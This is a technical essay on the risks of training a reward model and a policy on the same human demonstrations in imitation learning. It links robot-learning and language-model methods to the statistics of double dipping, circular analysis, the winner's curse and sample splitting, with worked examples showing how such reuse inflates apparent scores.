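# Risks of using the same human demonstrations to train both the reward and the policy

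## What does it mean to train a reward and a policy on the same demonstrations?

In imitation learning, a system learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. Each example, called a demonstration, might be the path of a robot arm under a person's control or a written answer to a question. The trained system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation is its policy. A policy can learn by copying the demonstrations directly. Alternatively, an algorithm can use the demonstrations to infer a reward, which is a function that scores behaviour, and the policy can then learn by reinforcement learning, practising until it scores well. Many systems do both with the same demonstrations, and some also use them to evaluate the result. Statisticians distrust this kind of reuse because a model tends to look better on the data used to build it than on fresh data. How far the same worry applies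 to learned rewards and policies is an open question.

Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used the same demonstrations to train both the reward and the policy for simulated robot arms that lifted and stacked blocks. For each task, they collected 100 demonstrations from people steering the arm by hand. They used these recordings to train a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes expert behaviour from the policy's own, and its output became the policy's reward. They also added the recordings to the policy's replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the policy trains. So when the policy trained on part of a demonstration, the reward for that part came from a classifier that had been trained on the same recordings as examples of expert behaviour.

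The researchers used the simulator's own task reward (1 for each step in which the task is solved, 0 otherwise) only for evaluation. They also kept 25 extra demonstrations out of training to check the discriminator, and a standard version of the method failed that check.

### Copying, inferring and discriminating

Write $D$ for the set of demonstrations, $s$ for a situation, $a$ for an action, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Behaviour cloning picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

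$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the situation-action pairs in $D$. For a language model, $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $a$ is the next token (a word or part of one). The procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning for language models.

A cloned policy trains only on situations that the expert reached, so one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give the classic bound, in which the guarantee on expected mistakes grows as $T^2\epsilon$ for an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step over $T$ steps. It grows only as $T\epsilon$ if an expert can label the situations the policy reaches. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, these terms are 100 and 1. The first bound may be too pessimistic.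 Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, report newer theory in which long tasks carry no such penalty if training minimises the cloning loss exactly, which cannot be guaranteed with large neural networks. Concern about compounding errors is still a large part of why people want a reward as well as a cloned policy, since a reward lets the policy practise in situations that nobody demonstrated.

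Inverse reinforcement learning gets that reward by asking what the expert could have been trying to achieve. In the form that Zeng and colleagues use, it looks for the reward $r$ whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable:

$$\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi^{*}_{r}(a \mid s)]$$

The policy $\pi^{*}_{r}$ earns the most reward under $r$ after a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The objective is the cloning objective with the added constraint that the policy must be the best one for some reward. That reward is not unique. In a task of fixed length, adding ten points to every action's reward changes no choices, so the demonstrations fit both rewards equally well. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the underlying reward cannot be recovered from demonstrations alone.

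Discriminator rewards give up on the expert's purpose and aim at resemblance. Let $C(s)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the classifier's estimate that situation $s$ came from the expert. Training pushes $C$ up on demonstrations and down on the policy's own behaviour:

$$\max_{C}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\,[\log C(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi}\,[\log(1 - C(s))]$$

The second average runs over situations that the current policy reaches. In the block-lifting work, the reward was $-\log(1 - C(s))$, which is about 0.7 when the classifier gives a 50% probability that the situation came from an expert, 2.3 at 90%, and 4.6 at 99%. Adversarial imitation alternates between training the policy to increase this reward and retraining the classifier on the policy's new behaviour.

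The reward therefore keeps changing. If imitation succeeded completely, the best classifier could do no better than guess, and the reward would be the same everywhere. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* stresses that a discriminating reward is neither the true reward nor one that explains the expert's choices. A high reward means that this classifier, trained on these recordings, could not tell the policy from the person, but it doesn't show whether the block left the table.

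### Four uses of one dataset

A set of demonstrations can enter a system at four points.

Demonstrations can shape the representation, the form in which the system takes in its surroundings. At one extreme, they may only be used to rescale the inputs. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and tested a scheme that rescales the inputs to every network using the mean and spread of each sensor reading in the demonstrations. The choice of scaling often mattered more than the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. At the other extreme, demonstrations train the whole network that later supplies features to both the reward and the policy.

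Demonstrations can supply the reward through inverse reinforcement learning, a discriminator, or a more direct comparison. In *Watch and Match*, Haldar, Mathur and colleagues (2022) score each attempt by how little it would have to change to match the demonstration, as measured by optimal transport.

The demonstrations can seed the policy. Policy seeding means cloning the demonstrations to get a starting policy, or mixing them into the training data for reinforcement learning.

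People can also use the learned reward to evaluate the policy, both at the end, when they report a score or pick the best of several trained policies, and during training. For example, Żołna and colleagues restart an attempt once the discriminator's score has stayed above that attempt's median for ten steps, so a classifier trained on the demonstrations determines when the robot has done enough.

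Which of these uses occur together depends on the family of methods.

| Method | Representation | Reward | Seeding | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | Sometimes, through input scaling | Yes, through the discriminator | Often, by cloning or replay | Partly, during training; the task reward usually gives the final score |
| Offline reward labelling | No separate step | Yes | Often | The task reward gives the final score |
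| Language models, standard fine-tuning | Yes, through the fine-tuned weights | No; human preferences train it | Yes | Sometimes, as reference answers |
| Language models, demonstrations only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly separate benchmarks |

Offline reward labelling is for cases where the robot cannot practise and must learn from stored recordings of mixed quality. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) train a reward model to tell demonstrations from unlabelled recordings, use it to assign a reward to every step of both, and train the policy on all of this data. They write that labelling the same data that trained the reward model is "prone to overfitting", so they train the reward model on only half of the unlabelled recordings. They did not halve the demonstrations, which were scarce, with 161 to 298 per task in the robot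 experiments and as few as one elsewhere. In *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) can label a whole dataset by how well it matches a single demonstration, which leaves no other demonstrations to hold out.

Language models need two rows because only some methods train the reward and the policy on the same demonstrations. The standard pipeline, as Zeng and colleagues describe it, fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and trains the reward model on a separate dataset of human choices between pairs of answers. This preference data also costs money, and several methods do without it. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) learns a reward and a policy jointly from one demonstration dataset. In Zeng and colleagues' version of this idea, the demonstrated answer always counts as better than the model's own. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and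 colleagues (2025) extract a reward from the fine-tuned model itself and use it to train that model further.

*Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), a robotics paper, describes the fullest reuse among recent systems. The researchers fine-tune one large pretrained model on one imitation dataset, both to copy the recorded actions and to predict how many steps remain until the goal. The reward for an action is the drop in predicted steps remaining. When the prediction falls close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. The practising policy starts from a saved copy of the same model, so the system uses the demonstrations in all four ways. The researchers report large gains. On one set of tasks, 10% more robot time spent on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as much imitation data raised it only to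 60%.

Reusing demonstrations on this scale is optional. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also begin by cloning demonstrations, but they test their reward model on held-out demonstrations. They then adapt it using human labels on about 100 of the cloned policy's own attempts, which adds information missing from the demonstrations.

### Apparent alignment and inflation

Suppose that training on $D$ produces a policy $\pi_D$. Let $S(\pi; D)$ be the score that a policy gets on a reward or test built from $D$. The apparent alignment of the trained policy is $S(\pi_D; D)$, its score on the demonstrations available. Now let $D'$ be a second set of the same size, recorded independently from the same expert under the same conditions, and used nowhere in training. Inflation is the average difference:

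$$\text{inflation} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\pi_D; D) - S(\pi_D; D')\,]$$

Inflation is the score a policy gets from a reward learned from the same demonstrations it was trained on, minus the score that policy gets from a reward learned from fresh demonstrations, averaged over the sets of demonstrations that could have been collected. If the first score averages 0.90 and the second averages 0.80, inflation is 0.10.

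Inflation is only part of the distance between a score and the truth. Let $V(\pi_D)$ be how well the policy really does the task, on the same scale. Then

$$S(\pi_D; D) - V(\pi_D) = [S(\pi_D; D) - S(\pi_D; D')] + [S(\pi_D; D') - V(\pi_D)]$$

The first bracket averages to the inflation, which fresh demonstrations from the same source would reveal. The second bracket is the error that those fresh demonstrations also contain, so splitting or holding out data from that source will not reveal or remove it.

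### Three harms that need not come together

A good policy can still have an inflated score. The robot lifts the block, but less often than you would expect from the score. This can lead people to make the wrong decisions about whether to deploy, whether to collect more data, and which version to keep. The risk is fairly easy to miss in published benchmarks, because their tasks come with a true reward that can serve as an independent check, whereas people mostly use imitation where no such reward exists. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (2024) addresses that situation with "blind model selection", which chooses among trained policies using surrogate rewards instead of the environment's own. If every candidate's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but if the scores are most inflated for the candidates that fitted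 the quirks of the demonstrations most closely, blind selection will tend to prefer those candidates.

Reusing the demonstrations can also make the policy worse, because errors in the reward train it toward the wrong behavior. Orsini and colleagues found little benefit from replaying demonstrations during adversarial imitation. On a simulated humanoid, replaying even one expert step for every 256 of the policy's own steps significantly hurt performance. They suspect one reason is a discriminator that overfits the demonstrations and rewards them too highly.

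There is good evidence that a policy can far outperform cloning even when the same demonstration is used for several purposes. Haldar and colleagues used a single human demonstration per task to pretrain the policy, to keep it close to the cloned behaviour during practice, and to define the reward. On a real robot arm, the resulting policies succeeded 90.1% of the time across 14 tasks, against 36.1% for cloning alone. Because the experiment used only one demonstration per task, it doesn't show whether independent demonstrations for the reward would have done better still.

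Harm is hardest to detect when the policy and the reward share the same error. Suppose that in all 100 recordings the operator reached for the block from the left, because the camera stood on the right. The policy learns to reach from the left, and a reward learned from those recordings scores a left-hand approach highly. If the block is then placed against the left wall, the policy fails, but the score may stay high. This can happen without any inflation. Another 100 recordings by the same operator at the same table would produce much the same reward, so the error belongs to the second bracket. Revealing it requires a different operator or a direct check on the block. Ghasemipour and colleagues' system has this structure, since it uses one dataset to train both the policy and the success detector. They report that the detector was very robust even with little data, and a human operator could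 end an attempt by hand.

### Two literatures

The concern about reuse comes from statistics, where testing a finding on the data that suggested it is called "double dipping". The systems that reuse demonstrations come from imitation and reward learning, and researchers there and in statistics seldom cite each other. When Żołna and colleagues explain why discriminators rely on irrelevant features, they draw on research into causality and earlier work on discriminator overfitting, not on the statistics of double dipping or sample splitting. In one exception, a proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) divides the demonstrations into two sets so that the second stays independent of the first.

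Connections between the two fields are mostly inferred, and a result in one does not by itself prove anything in the other. Theorems about double dipping usually concern a fixed set of measurements and a test with known properties, whereas a policy in training changes which situations it encounters, and so changes what the reward has to score. If a discriminator overfits 100 demonstrations, that shows 100 were too few for that discriminator, but not that sharing them with the policy caused the harm, or that giving the discriminator 50 of its own would have helped. To show that, an experiment would have to train the same kind of policy from the same total number of demonstrations, once with the reward and policy sharing them all and once with the demonstrations split between the two, and compare the results on a measure independent of those demonstrations.

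## Why does using the same data twice mislead in statistics?

Economists were already arguing about this kind of reuse in the 1940s. Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement without Theory*, criticised a book for measuring business cycles without a theory of what produces them. In the dispute that followed, he admitted in 1949 that researchers "constantly take hints from the data" about which hypotheses to test on that same data, although they know this affects how far they can trust the test. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, quote the remark as an early warning about double dipping.

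A significance test measures how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one observed. The calculation assumes the researcher chose the pattern before looking at the data. Suppose someone checks 20 unrelated patterns in pure noise and reports the strongest. Each has a 5% chance of passing the usual threshold, but the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

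By the 1990s, statistical packages automatically tried many subsets of the available variables and kept one that fitted well. Analysts then reported a standard measure of quality for that subset, as though they had picked it in advance. Breiman (1992), in *The Little Bootstrap and Other Methods for Dimensionality Selection in Regression*, called this "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". In one of his examples, none of the variables is related to the outcome, yet a popular selection rule, Mallows's $C_p$, still keeps about 16% of them. With 40 variables and noise of variance 1, the rule keeps about six, and the true error of the selected model averages about 23, on a scale where a model with no variables scores 0. The rule's estimate of that error averages about −10, even though the error is a sum of squares and cannot be negative.

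Breiman's standard for judging remedies was a second dataset, generated in the same way as the first and used only to measure the error. He added that hardly anyone does this in practice. The fresh demonstrations $D'$ in the definition of inflation serve the same purpose.

### Circular analysis

The best-known demonstration comes from a 2009 brain-imaging paper by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They analysed scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed the kind of object and the kind of judgement. They first used all the scanning runs to pick out the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that responded differently in any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and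 tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

They ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels using data independent of the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the object fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The apparent discovery about the judgement was therefore an artefact, and the one about the object was real but exaggerated. Splitting the data into odd and even runs had not prevented this, because they had already used both halves to choose the voxels.

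Their second example is milder and probably closer to everyday practice. They simulated a region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located it with a rigorous test of A against D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The true difference was zero, but 20 of 100 simulations showed a significant difference at the 5% level, and 9 did at the 1% level. The test had found the right region, but it had also included voxels at the edges whose noise happened to favour A, which biased the second comparison.

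Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked the 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 contained an analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to those claims. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and thought journals had an incentive to overlook it.

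*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes circular analysis in its list. In its example, a treatment has no overall effect on neurons' firing rates, but when the researchers sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, a significant difference between the groups appears. Some neurons are in the low group only because their reading happened to be low that day, and those tend to rise at the next measurement with or without treatment.

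### The winner's curse

In the simplest case, we measure $n$ candidates once each, pick the one with the largest measurement, and report that measurement as its value. Candidate $k$ has true value $\mu_k$, and its measurement $Y_k$ adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each measurement is right on average, but the largest is more likely than the rest to have been raised by noise, so the reported value tends to be too high. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

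With two candidates, its size has an exact formula. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the distance between them. If the true values are equal, the average is unbiased, and the distance between the measurements averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the winner's measurement is too high by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $0.56\sigma$. If the true values differ by $\delta$, the overstatement is

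$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_{\hat{k}} - \mu_{\hat{k}}\,] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-\delta^2/4\sigma^2}$$

where $\hat{k}$ is the candidate that won. It falls to $0.21\sigma$ when the gap is twice the noise and to $0.01\sigma$ when the gap is four times the noise.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. If they are all equally good, it is $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $2.5\sigma$ for 100 and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000. A laboratory might train 100 versions of a robot policy, all of which really succeed half the time, and test each on 25 attempts. The noise in each success rate is about 10 percentage points, so the version with the highest score will appear to succeed about 75% of the time. In another 25 attempts, it would probably succeed around 50% of the time.

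Neufeld and colleagues simulated how using the same data twice affects confidence intervals. A 90% confidence interval is calculated by a method that should produce a range containing the true value 90% of the time. Coverage is how often it actually does. They used 100 candidates and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The first candidate had a true value of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong), and the other 99 had a true value of 0. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets, picked the winner in each and calculated the standard interval around its measurement. They did the same for two other common analyses. One uses a regression tree to find a subgroup with a high average and estimates that average. The other sorts observations into two clusters and estimates the difference between them.

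| Coverage of a nominal 90% interval | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a winner | 0.85% | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Regression tree | 35.8% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Clustering | 37.0% | 85.8% | 90.6% |

The first figure is surprising but easy to check. The standard interval extends 1.645 on either side of the largest measurement, so with no signal it misses the true value of 0 whenever that measurement exceeds 1.645. A single measurement has a 95% chance of staying below that level. All 100 stay below it with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, and chance can explain the difference between this and the simulated 0.85%.

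With a medium signal, the first candidate wins about 82% of the time. In the remaining 18%, the winner's true value is 0 and its measurement is usually well above 2, so the interval nearly always misses the true value. Those cases account for most of the lost coverage. With a strong signal, the first candidate wins almost every time, so choosing it from the data is no different from naming it beforehand.

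The problem is therefore worst when the signal is weak. When the candidates are hard to tell apart, noise determines which one measures best, and the winning measurement includes that noise. The strength of the signal depends on the amount of data as well as on the candidates. Averaging four measurements of each candidate halves the noise, so a lead of 3.5 becomes as clear as a lead of 7 was with a single measurement.

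Real data show the same pattern. Neufeld and colleagues used an algorithm to sort blood cells of two known types into two clusters, then tested 1,000 genes for a difference between the clusters. The naive analysis flagged 800 genes. Four methods that try to allow for the reuse flagged between 644 and 714, most of which were also among the 800. The naive count is probably too high, but the two cell types are so distinct that a high count is reasonable. On cells of a single type, where there should have been little or nothing to find, the naive test's results were further from what chance should give than those of the other four methods.

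### Which guarantee to ask for

One way to repair the interval is to widen it. The Bonferroni correction makes all $n$ intervals wide enough that, with 90% probability, they all contain their true values. For 100 candidates, each interval must extend 3.29 standard errors on each side instead of 1.645. The guarantee covers every candidate, so it holds no matter which one you pick or how you pick it.

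This delivers unconditional coverage: across all the datasets that could have arisen, the interval for whichever candidate won contains that candidate's true value at least 90% of the time. Conditional coverage is stricter and requires the same success rate among the datasets in which any particular candidate won:

$$\Pr(\mu_{\hat{k}} \in \text{interval} \mid \hat{k} = k) \ge 0.9 \quad \text{for every } k$$

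An interval that meets the conditional standard also meets the unconditional one, because an average of coverage rates that are all at least 90% is itself at least 90%. The reverse does not hold, as Neufeld and colleagues show with an example in which the first candidate has a true value of 4 and all the others 0. The Bonferroni interval contained the winner's true value in 98.3% of the simulations, well above its nominal level. It did so in 100% of the simulations where the first candidate won, but in 81.1% of those where another candidate won. In the latter simulations, the standard interval never contained the winner's true value.

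Neufeld and colleagues think scientists should want the conditional guarantee. They describe a government that tries out several programmes and adopts the one with the best results. With Bonferroni intervals, the government will be overconfident mainly when it has adopted the wrong programme, which is also when a reliable estimate would be most useful. The high overall coverage rate is little reassurance, because it comes from the cases in which the choice was right. Unlike unconditional coverage, conditional coverage also leads directly to a significance test for the selected candidate.

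Unconditional coverage also has advantages. It may be enough for someone who applies a procedure thousands of times and cares only about the overall error rate. Simultaneous intervals also remain valid when nobody recorded how the choice was made, as long as the list of candidates was fixed in advance. Neufeld and colleagues accept that the conditional standard can be so demanding that nothing can be concluded from the data, and that unconditional coverage may then be the realistic goal. For a single system about to be deployed, I think their argument about the wrong programme is stronger.

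### Conditioning on the selection

Statisticians call the methods that give valid answers about a question chosen from the data post-selection inference, or selective inference. One of them uses all the data both to choose and to estimate, and corrects the calculation. If candidate $k$ won and the runner-up measured $l$, then $Y_k$ must have been above $l$. The right distribution for it is therefore a normal curve with everything below $l$ cut off:

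$$Y_k \mid \{k \text{ won, runner-up} = l\} \ \sim\ N(\mu_k, \sigma^2) \ \text{restricted to } (l, \infty)$$

An interval calculated from this curve has conditional coverage. Because the interval is conditioned on $k$ having won, only the margin of the win counts as evidence about $k$'s value.

Suppose the noise is 1 and the winner measured 4. If the runner-up measured 1, the corrected 90% interval runs from 2.3 to 5.6, almost the same as the standard one. If the runner-up measured 3.9, the corrected interval runs from about −26 to 4.4. A candidate with a terrible true value would rarely beat 3.9, but when it did, it would win narrowly, as the winner did here. The corrected interval doesn't count the win itself as evidence, so very little remains to rule out a terrible true value. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that intervals of this kind can have infinite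 width on average.

The method lets the analyst use every observation to make the choice, so the choice is as good as the data allow. When the winner is clear, it also keeps nearly all the information for the estimate. Its main practical weakness is that the analyst has to describe the selection rule mathematically. Perry, Panigrahi and Witten (2026), in *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning*, point out that each selection procedure needs its own derivation. If an analyst chose by looking at plots and following a hunch, there is no rule to condition on. Adding a little random noise to the data before making the choice can make the intervals much shorter, but most versions of this also need a tailored calculation.

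### Splitting the sample

In sample splitting, the analyst divides the observations into two independent parts, uses one to choose the question and the other to answer it. The noise that influenced the choice is absent from the second part, so ordinary methods work there without correction. The analyst can choose the question in any way, including by hunch, as long as they don't look at the second part first. Neufeld and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox.

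Splitting the data leaves less for each task. Suppose the same 100 candidates are each measured twice, and the first has a true value of 3.5 while the rest have 0. Averaging the two measurements and using the average for both tasks picks the right candidate about 99% of the time and overstates its value by only about 0.05. Choosing with the first measurement and estimating with the second removes the bias, but it picks the right candidate only 82% of the time and makes the estimate about 40% noisier. Reuse is the better option here. But if all 100 candidates have a true value of 0, reuse overstates the winner's value by about 1.8, while splitting gives a correct estimate on average, and choosing less accurately does no harm because every candidate is equally good.

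Splitting also discards information. The first part may hold much more information than the choice required, particularly when the winner was obvious, but the estimate doesn't use the rest. In the regression-tree simulations of Neufeld and colleagues, the confidence intervals from splitting were therefore no shorter with a strong signal than with a weak one. The intervals from conditioning became shorter as the signal grew, and their median length ended up below that of the intervals from splitting. Data carving, a hybrid of the two methods, uses the leftover information but brings back the difficult mathematics.

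Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest thinking of the data used for selection as "used up" in exchange for a specific question to test. Cross-fitting reduces this loss by repeating the analysis with the selection and test data swapped. They warn that in such schemes the researcher has to redo the selection from scratch in every round. Choosing the voxels once, from all the data, would bring back the original error.

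Sample splitting does not work when each candidate has only one measurement. If one half of the data leads you to choose candidate 4, that half contains the only measurement of candidate 4, so the other half cannot be used to check the choice. Data thinning gets around this by splitting each measurement into two noisier ones. Perry and colleagues add that sample splitting does not apply when the observations depend on one another, as in a social network, and that it can be unattractive when the sample is very small.

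### What carries over to demonstrations

Kriegeskorte and colleagues remark that choosing voxels is a crude form of training a classifier, and this is the best starting point for applying this work to learned rewards. Choosing gives each voxel a weight of 0 or 1, whereas a classifier can give it any weight. They also regard a trained classifier as a hypothesis drawn from the data, which must be tested on other data. The freedom to use any weight makes reusing the same data more misleading. With 100 scans and 100 voxels, a simple linear classifier can always separate two sets of scans perfectly, even if all the numbers are random.

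A discriminator is also a classifier, often with far more adjustable weights than there are demonstrations. From the many possible measures of the policy's behaviour, training selects one on which these particular demonstrations score well. Inverse reinforcement learning selects a reward in the same way. If the operator happened to pause before gripping the block in most of the recordings, the reward may come to favour pausing. A policy cloned from the same recordings will tend to pause too, and will score higher for it.

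A policy with no exposure to those demonstrations would not get that credit, except by luck. The reward would be just as badly fitted, but its errors would be unrelated to the policy's habits. Exposure can be indirect, because a policy trained to maximise the reward learns about the demonstrations through it. That training also selects the highest-scoring of the possible policies, so a winner's curse can arise at this second stage too.

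The comparison with statistics suggests that reusing demonstrations should do the most damage when they are few or inconsistent and the reward model is flexible, and little when they are plentiful and clear. The brain-imaging example also suggests that setting some demonstrations aside for the reward will not give an independent test if an earlier stage has already learned its features from all of them.

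The statistical remedies apply less well to learned rewards. Conditioning requires specifying the set of datasets that would have led to a particular reward, which nobody can do for a neural network, so the practical options are data splitting and related methods. Successive moments in one recording are closely related, so a split has to keep each demonstration whole, much as Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend keeping whole scanning runs together.

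Statistical inference and policy training differ most in what data reuse can damage. A confidence interval is meant to have a stated error rate, so it fails if reuse makes that rate wrong. A policy comes with no such guarantee, and it can be good even if its score is inflated. For example, when all candidates are measured with equal noise, the one with the highest measurement is still the best choice, however much that measurement overstates its quality.

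## How does reuse inflate a policy's apparent alignment?

Suppose a reward $\hat f$ gives every demonstration a score, and someone fitted that reward to a sample of $n$ demonstrations. Write $P_n\hat f$ for its average score on the sample and $P\hat f$ for the average score it would give to new demonstrations by the same expert. Then

$$P_n\hat f = P\hat f + (P_n - P)\hat f$$

The equation holds by definition, since its last term, the error, is the difference between the two averages. If $\hat f$ came from other data, the sample had no influence on it, so the error averages zero across samples, though some will score too high and others too low. But the error generally has a non-zero average if $\hat f$ came from the same demonstrations, because it then reflects their chance features as well as the expert's habits.

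The same term appears in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of an old policy's behaviour to estimate how well a new policy would do. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) divides the error of such an estimate into two parts. One is ordinary sampling error, which averages zero and would remain even with the true reward function. The other comes from replacing the true function with a fitted reward model. If the model was fitted to independent data, this second part also averages zero, even when the model is poor. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review, covers two ways to keep this second part small when the sample is large. One can assume that the fitted functions are not too complex, or split the sample, which is much simpler and needs weaker assumptions.

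Nothing so far makes the error positive. In reward learning it usually is, because the fitting procedure looks for a reward on which the demonstrations score well. Suppose it picks the $f$ with the highest average score on the sample minus some penalty $c(f)$, which might discourage large weights. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[P_n\hat f - c(\hat f)] \ \ge\ \max_f\,[Pf - c(f)] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[P\hat f - c(\hat f)]$$

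The first inequality holds because the function that scores best on a sample scores at least as well on that sample as any function picked beforehand. The second holds because no fitted function can beat the best one on new data. The penalties cancel, so $P_n\hat f$ is at least as large as $P\hat f$ on average. This is the winner's curse again, with reward functions as the candidates. The argument also covers a discriminator trained against a policy fixed in advance, since its second average, over the policy's behaviour, serves as the penalty.

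So far the inflated score belongs to the demonstrations. A policy picks it up to the extent that it reproduces them.

### Fifty demonstrations with a hundred features

Describe each demonstration by $d = 100$ numbers, called features, such as the speed of the arm at the moment of gripping or the length of a pause. Demonstration $i$ has the feature vector

$$x_i = m + \varepsilon_i$$

where $m$ is the expert's average and has squared length 1. The quirks $\varepsilon_i$ are independent normal noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Let the true reward have weights $m$ as well, so that a policy with average features $\mu$ is really worth $m\cdot\mu$. The expert is then worth $m\cdot m = 1$, and the quirks are worth nothing on average.

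The $n = 50$ demonstrations have average $\bar x$. The learned reward is linear with weights $\bar x$, so it scores a policy at $\bar x\cdot\mu$. An early and influential method, from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), begins similarly. It assumes a reward that is linear in known features, and in one version of the algorithm, the first weights are the expert's average features minus those of the starting policy. If all features are measured relative to the starting policy, that policy's average is zero and the first weights are $\bar x$.

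The example also assumes that the seeded policy's average features equal $\bar x$. Cloning achieves this if the policy reproduces each of the 50 recorded behaviours equally often. Abbeel and Ng show that such mixtures are always possible, because a policy that picks one of several others at random before each attempt has the average of their features. Their algorithm targets the same average without cloning, since it stops once the available policies can match the demonstrations' average features closely enough.

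Write $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average quirk, which has variance $1/n$ in each dimension. The policy's expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x\cdot\bar x] = m\cdot m + 2m\cdot\mathbb{E}[\bar\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\bar\varepsilon\cdot\bar\varepsilon] = 1 + 0 + \frac{d}{n} = 3$$

A fresh demonstration by the same expert has quirks unrelated to $\bar\varepsilon$, so under the same reward it scores $\mathbb{E}[\bar x\cdot x'] = 1$. The policy's true score is $\mathbb{E}[m\cdot\bar x] = 1$. The policy is therefore exactly as good as the expert on average but appears three times as good. The standard deviation of the score is only 0.4, so this inflation is typical.

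Suppose instead that 25 demonstrations train the reward and the other 25 train the policy. Their averages $\bar x_A$ and $\bar x_B$ have unrelated sampling errors, so the expected score is $\mathbb{E}[\bar x_A\cdot\bar x_B] = m\cdot m = 1$, which is correct. When both used the same demonstrations, the score was inflated by $d/n = 2$.

Writing the shared-data score as a sum over pairs of demonstrations shows where the extra 2 comes from:

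$$\bar x\cdot\bar x = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i x_i\cdot x_i + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\ne j} x_i\cdot x_j$$

The first sum compares each of the 50 demonstrations with itself. Each vector matches itself perfectly, including its quirks, and these self-comparisons contribute 2.02. The second sum compares different demonstrations and averages 0.98. The total score would be 1.1 with 1,000 demonstrations and 11 with 10. The inflation shrinks with more demonstrations and grows with every extra feature that both the reward and the policy can pick up.

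Jain and colleagues find a similar self-comparison in off-policy evaluation. In one of their examples, every action earns the same reward, so the policy's value should be easy to estimate. But after one training step, the reward model's prediction for each observation partly reflects that same observation, by an amount proportional to the observation's squared length divided by the number of observations. This effect persists when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of observations. With two actions, twice as many observations as features and a step size of 1, the estimate settles at half the true value. It is too low because this estimator subtracts the model's prediction from the observed reward. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the fitted function is used, and upward inflation comes from scoring a policy on its resemblance to the data.

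Neural network simulations by Jain and colleagues suggest that the bias from reuse can matter even when it is small in absolute terms. With 2,048 features and twice as many observations, reuse biased the estimated value by 0.0149. Their correction reduced the bias to 0.0006 without splitting the data. The uncorrected bias was almost as large as the corrected estimate's typical total error, which was about 0.018.

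### What the example assumes

The figure of 3 depends on the policy copying every quirk that the reward has absorbed. More generally, let the reward's weights be $m + r$ and the policy's features $m + p$, where the errors $r$ and $p$ each average zero. The expected score is then

$$1 + \mathbb{E}[r\cdot p]$$

Inflation is the average overlap between the two sets of errors. A policy that picks up a quarter of each quirk scores 1.5 instead of 3. If it can copy quirks in only 10 of the 100 dimensions, it scores 1.2. Some of the variation between recordings may also come from the surroundings, such as the block sliding a little or the gripper slipping. A policy can't reliably reproduce these accidents, so they inflate the demonstrations' scores but not the policy's.

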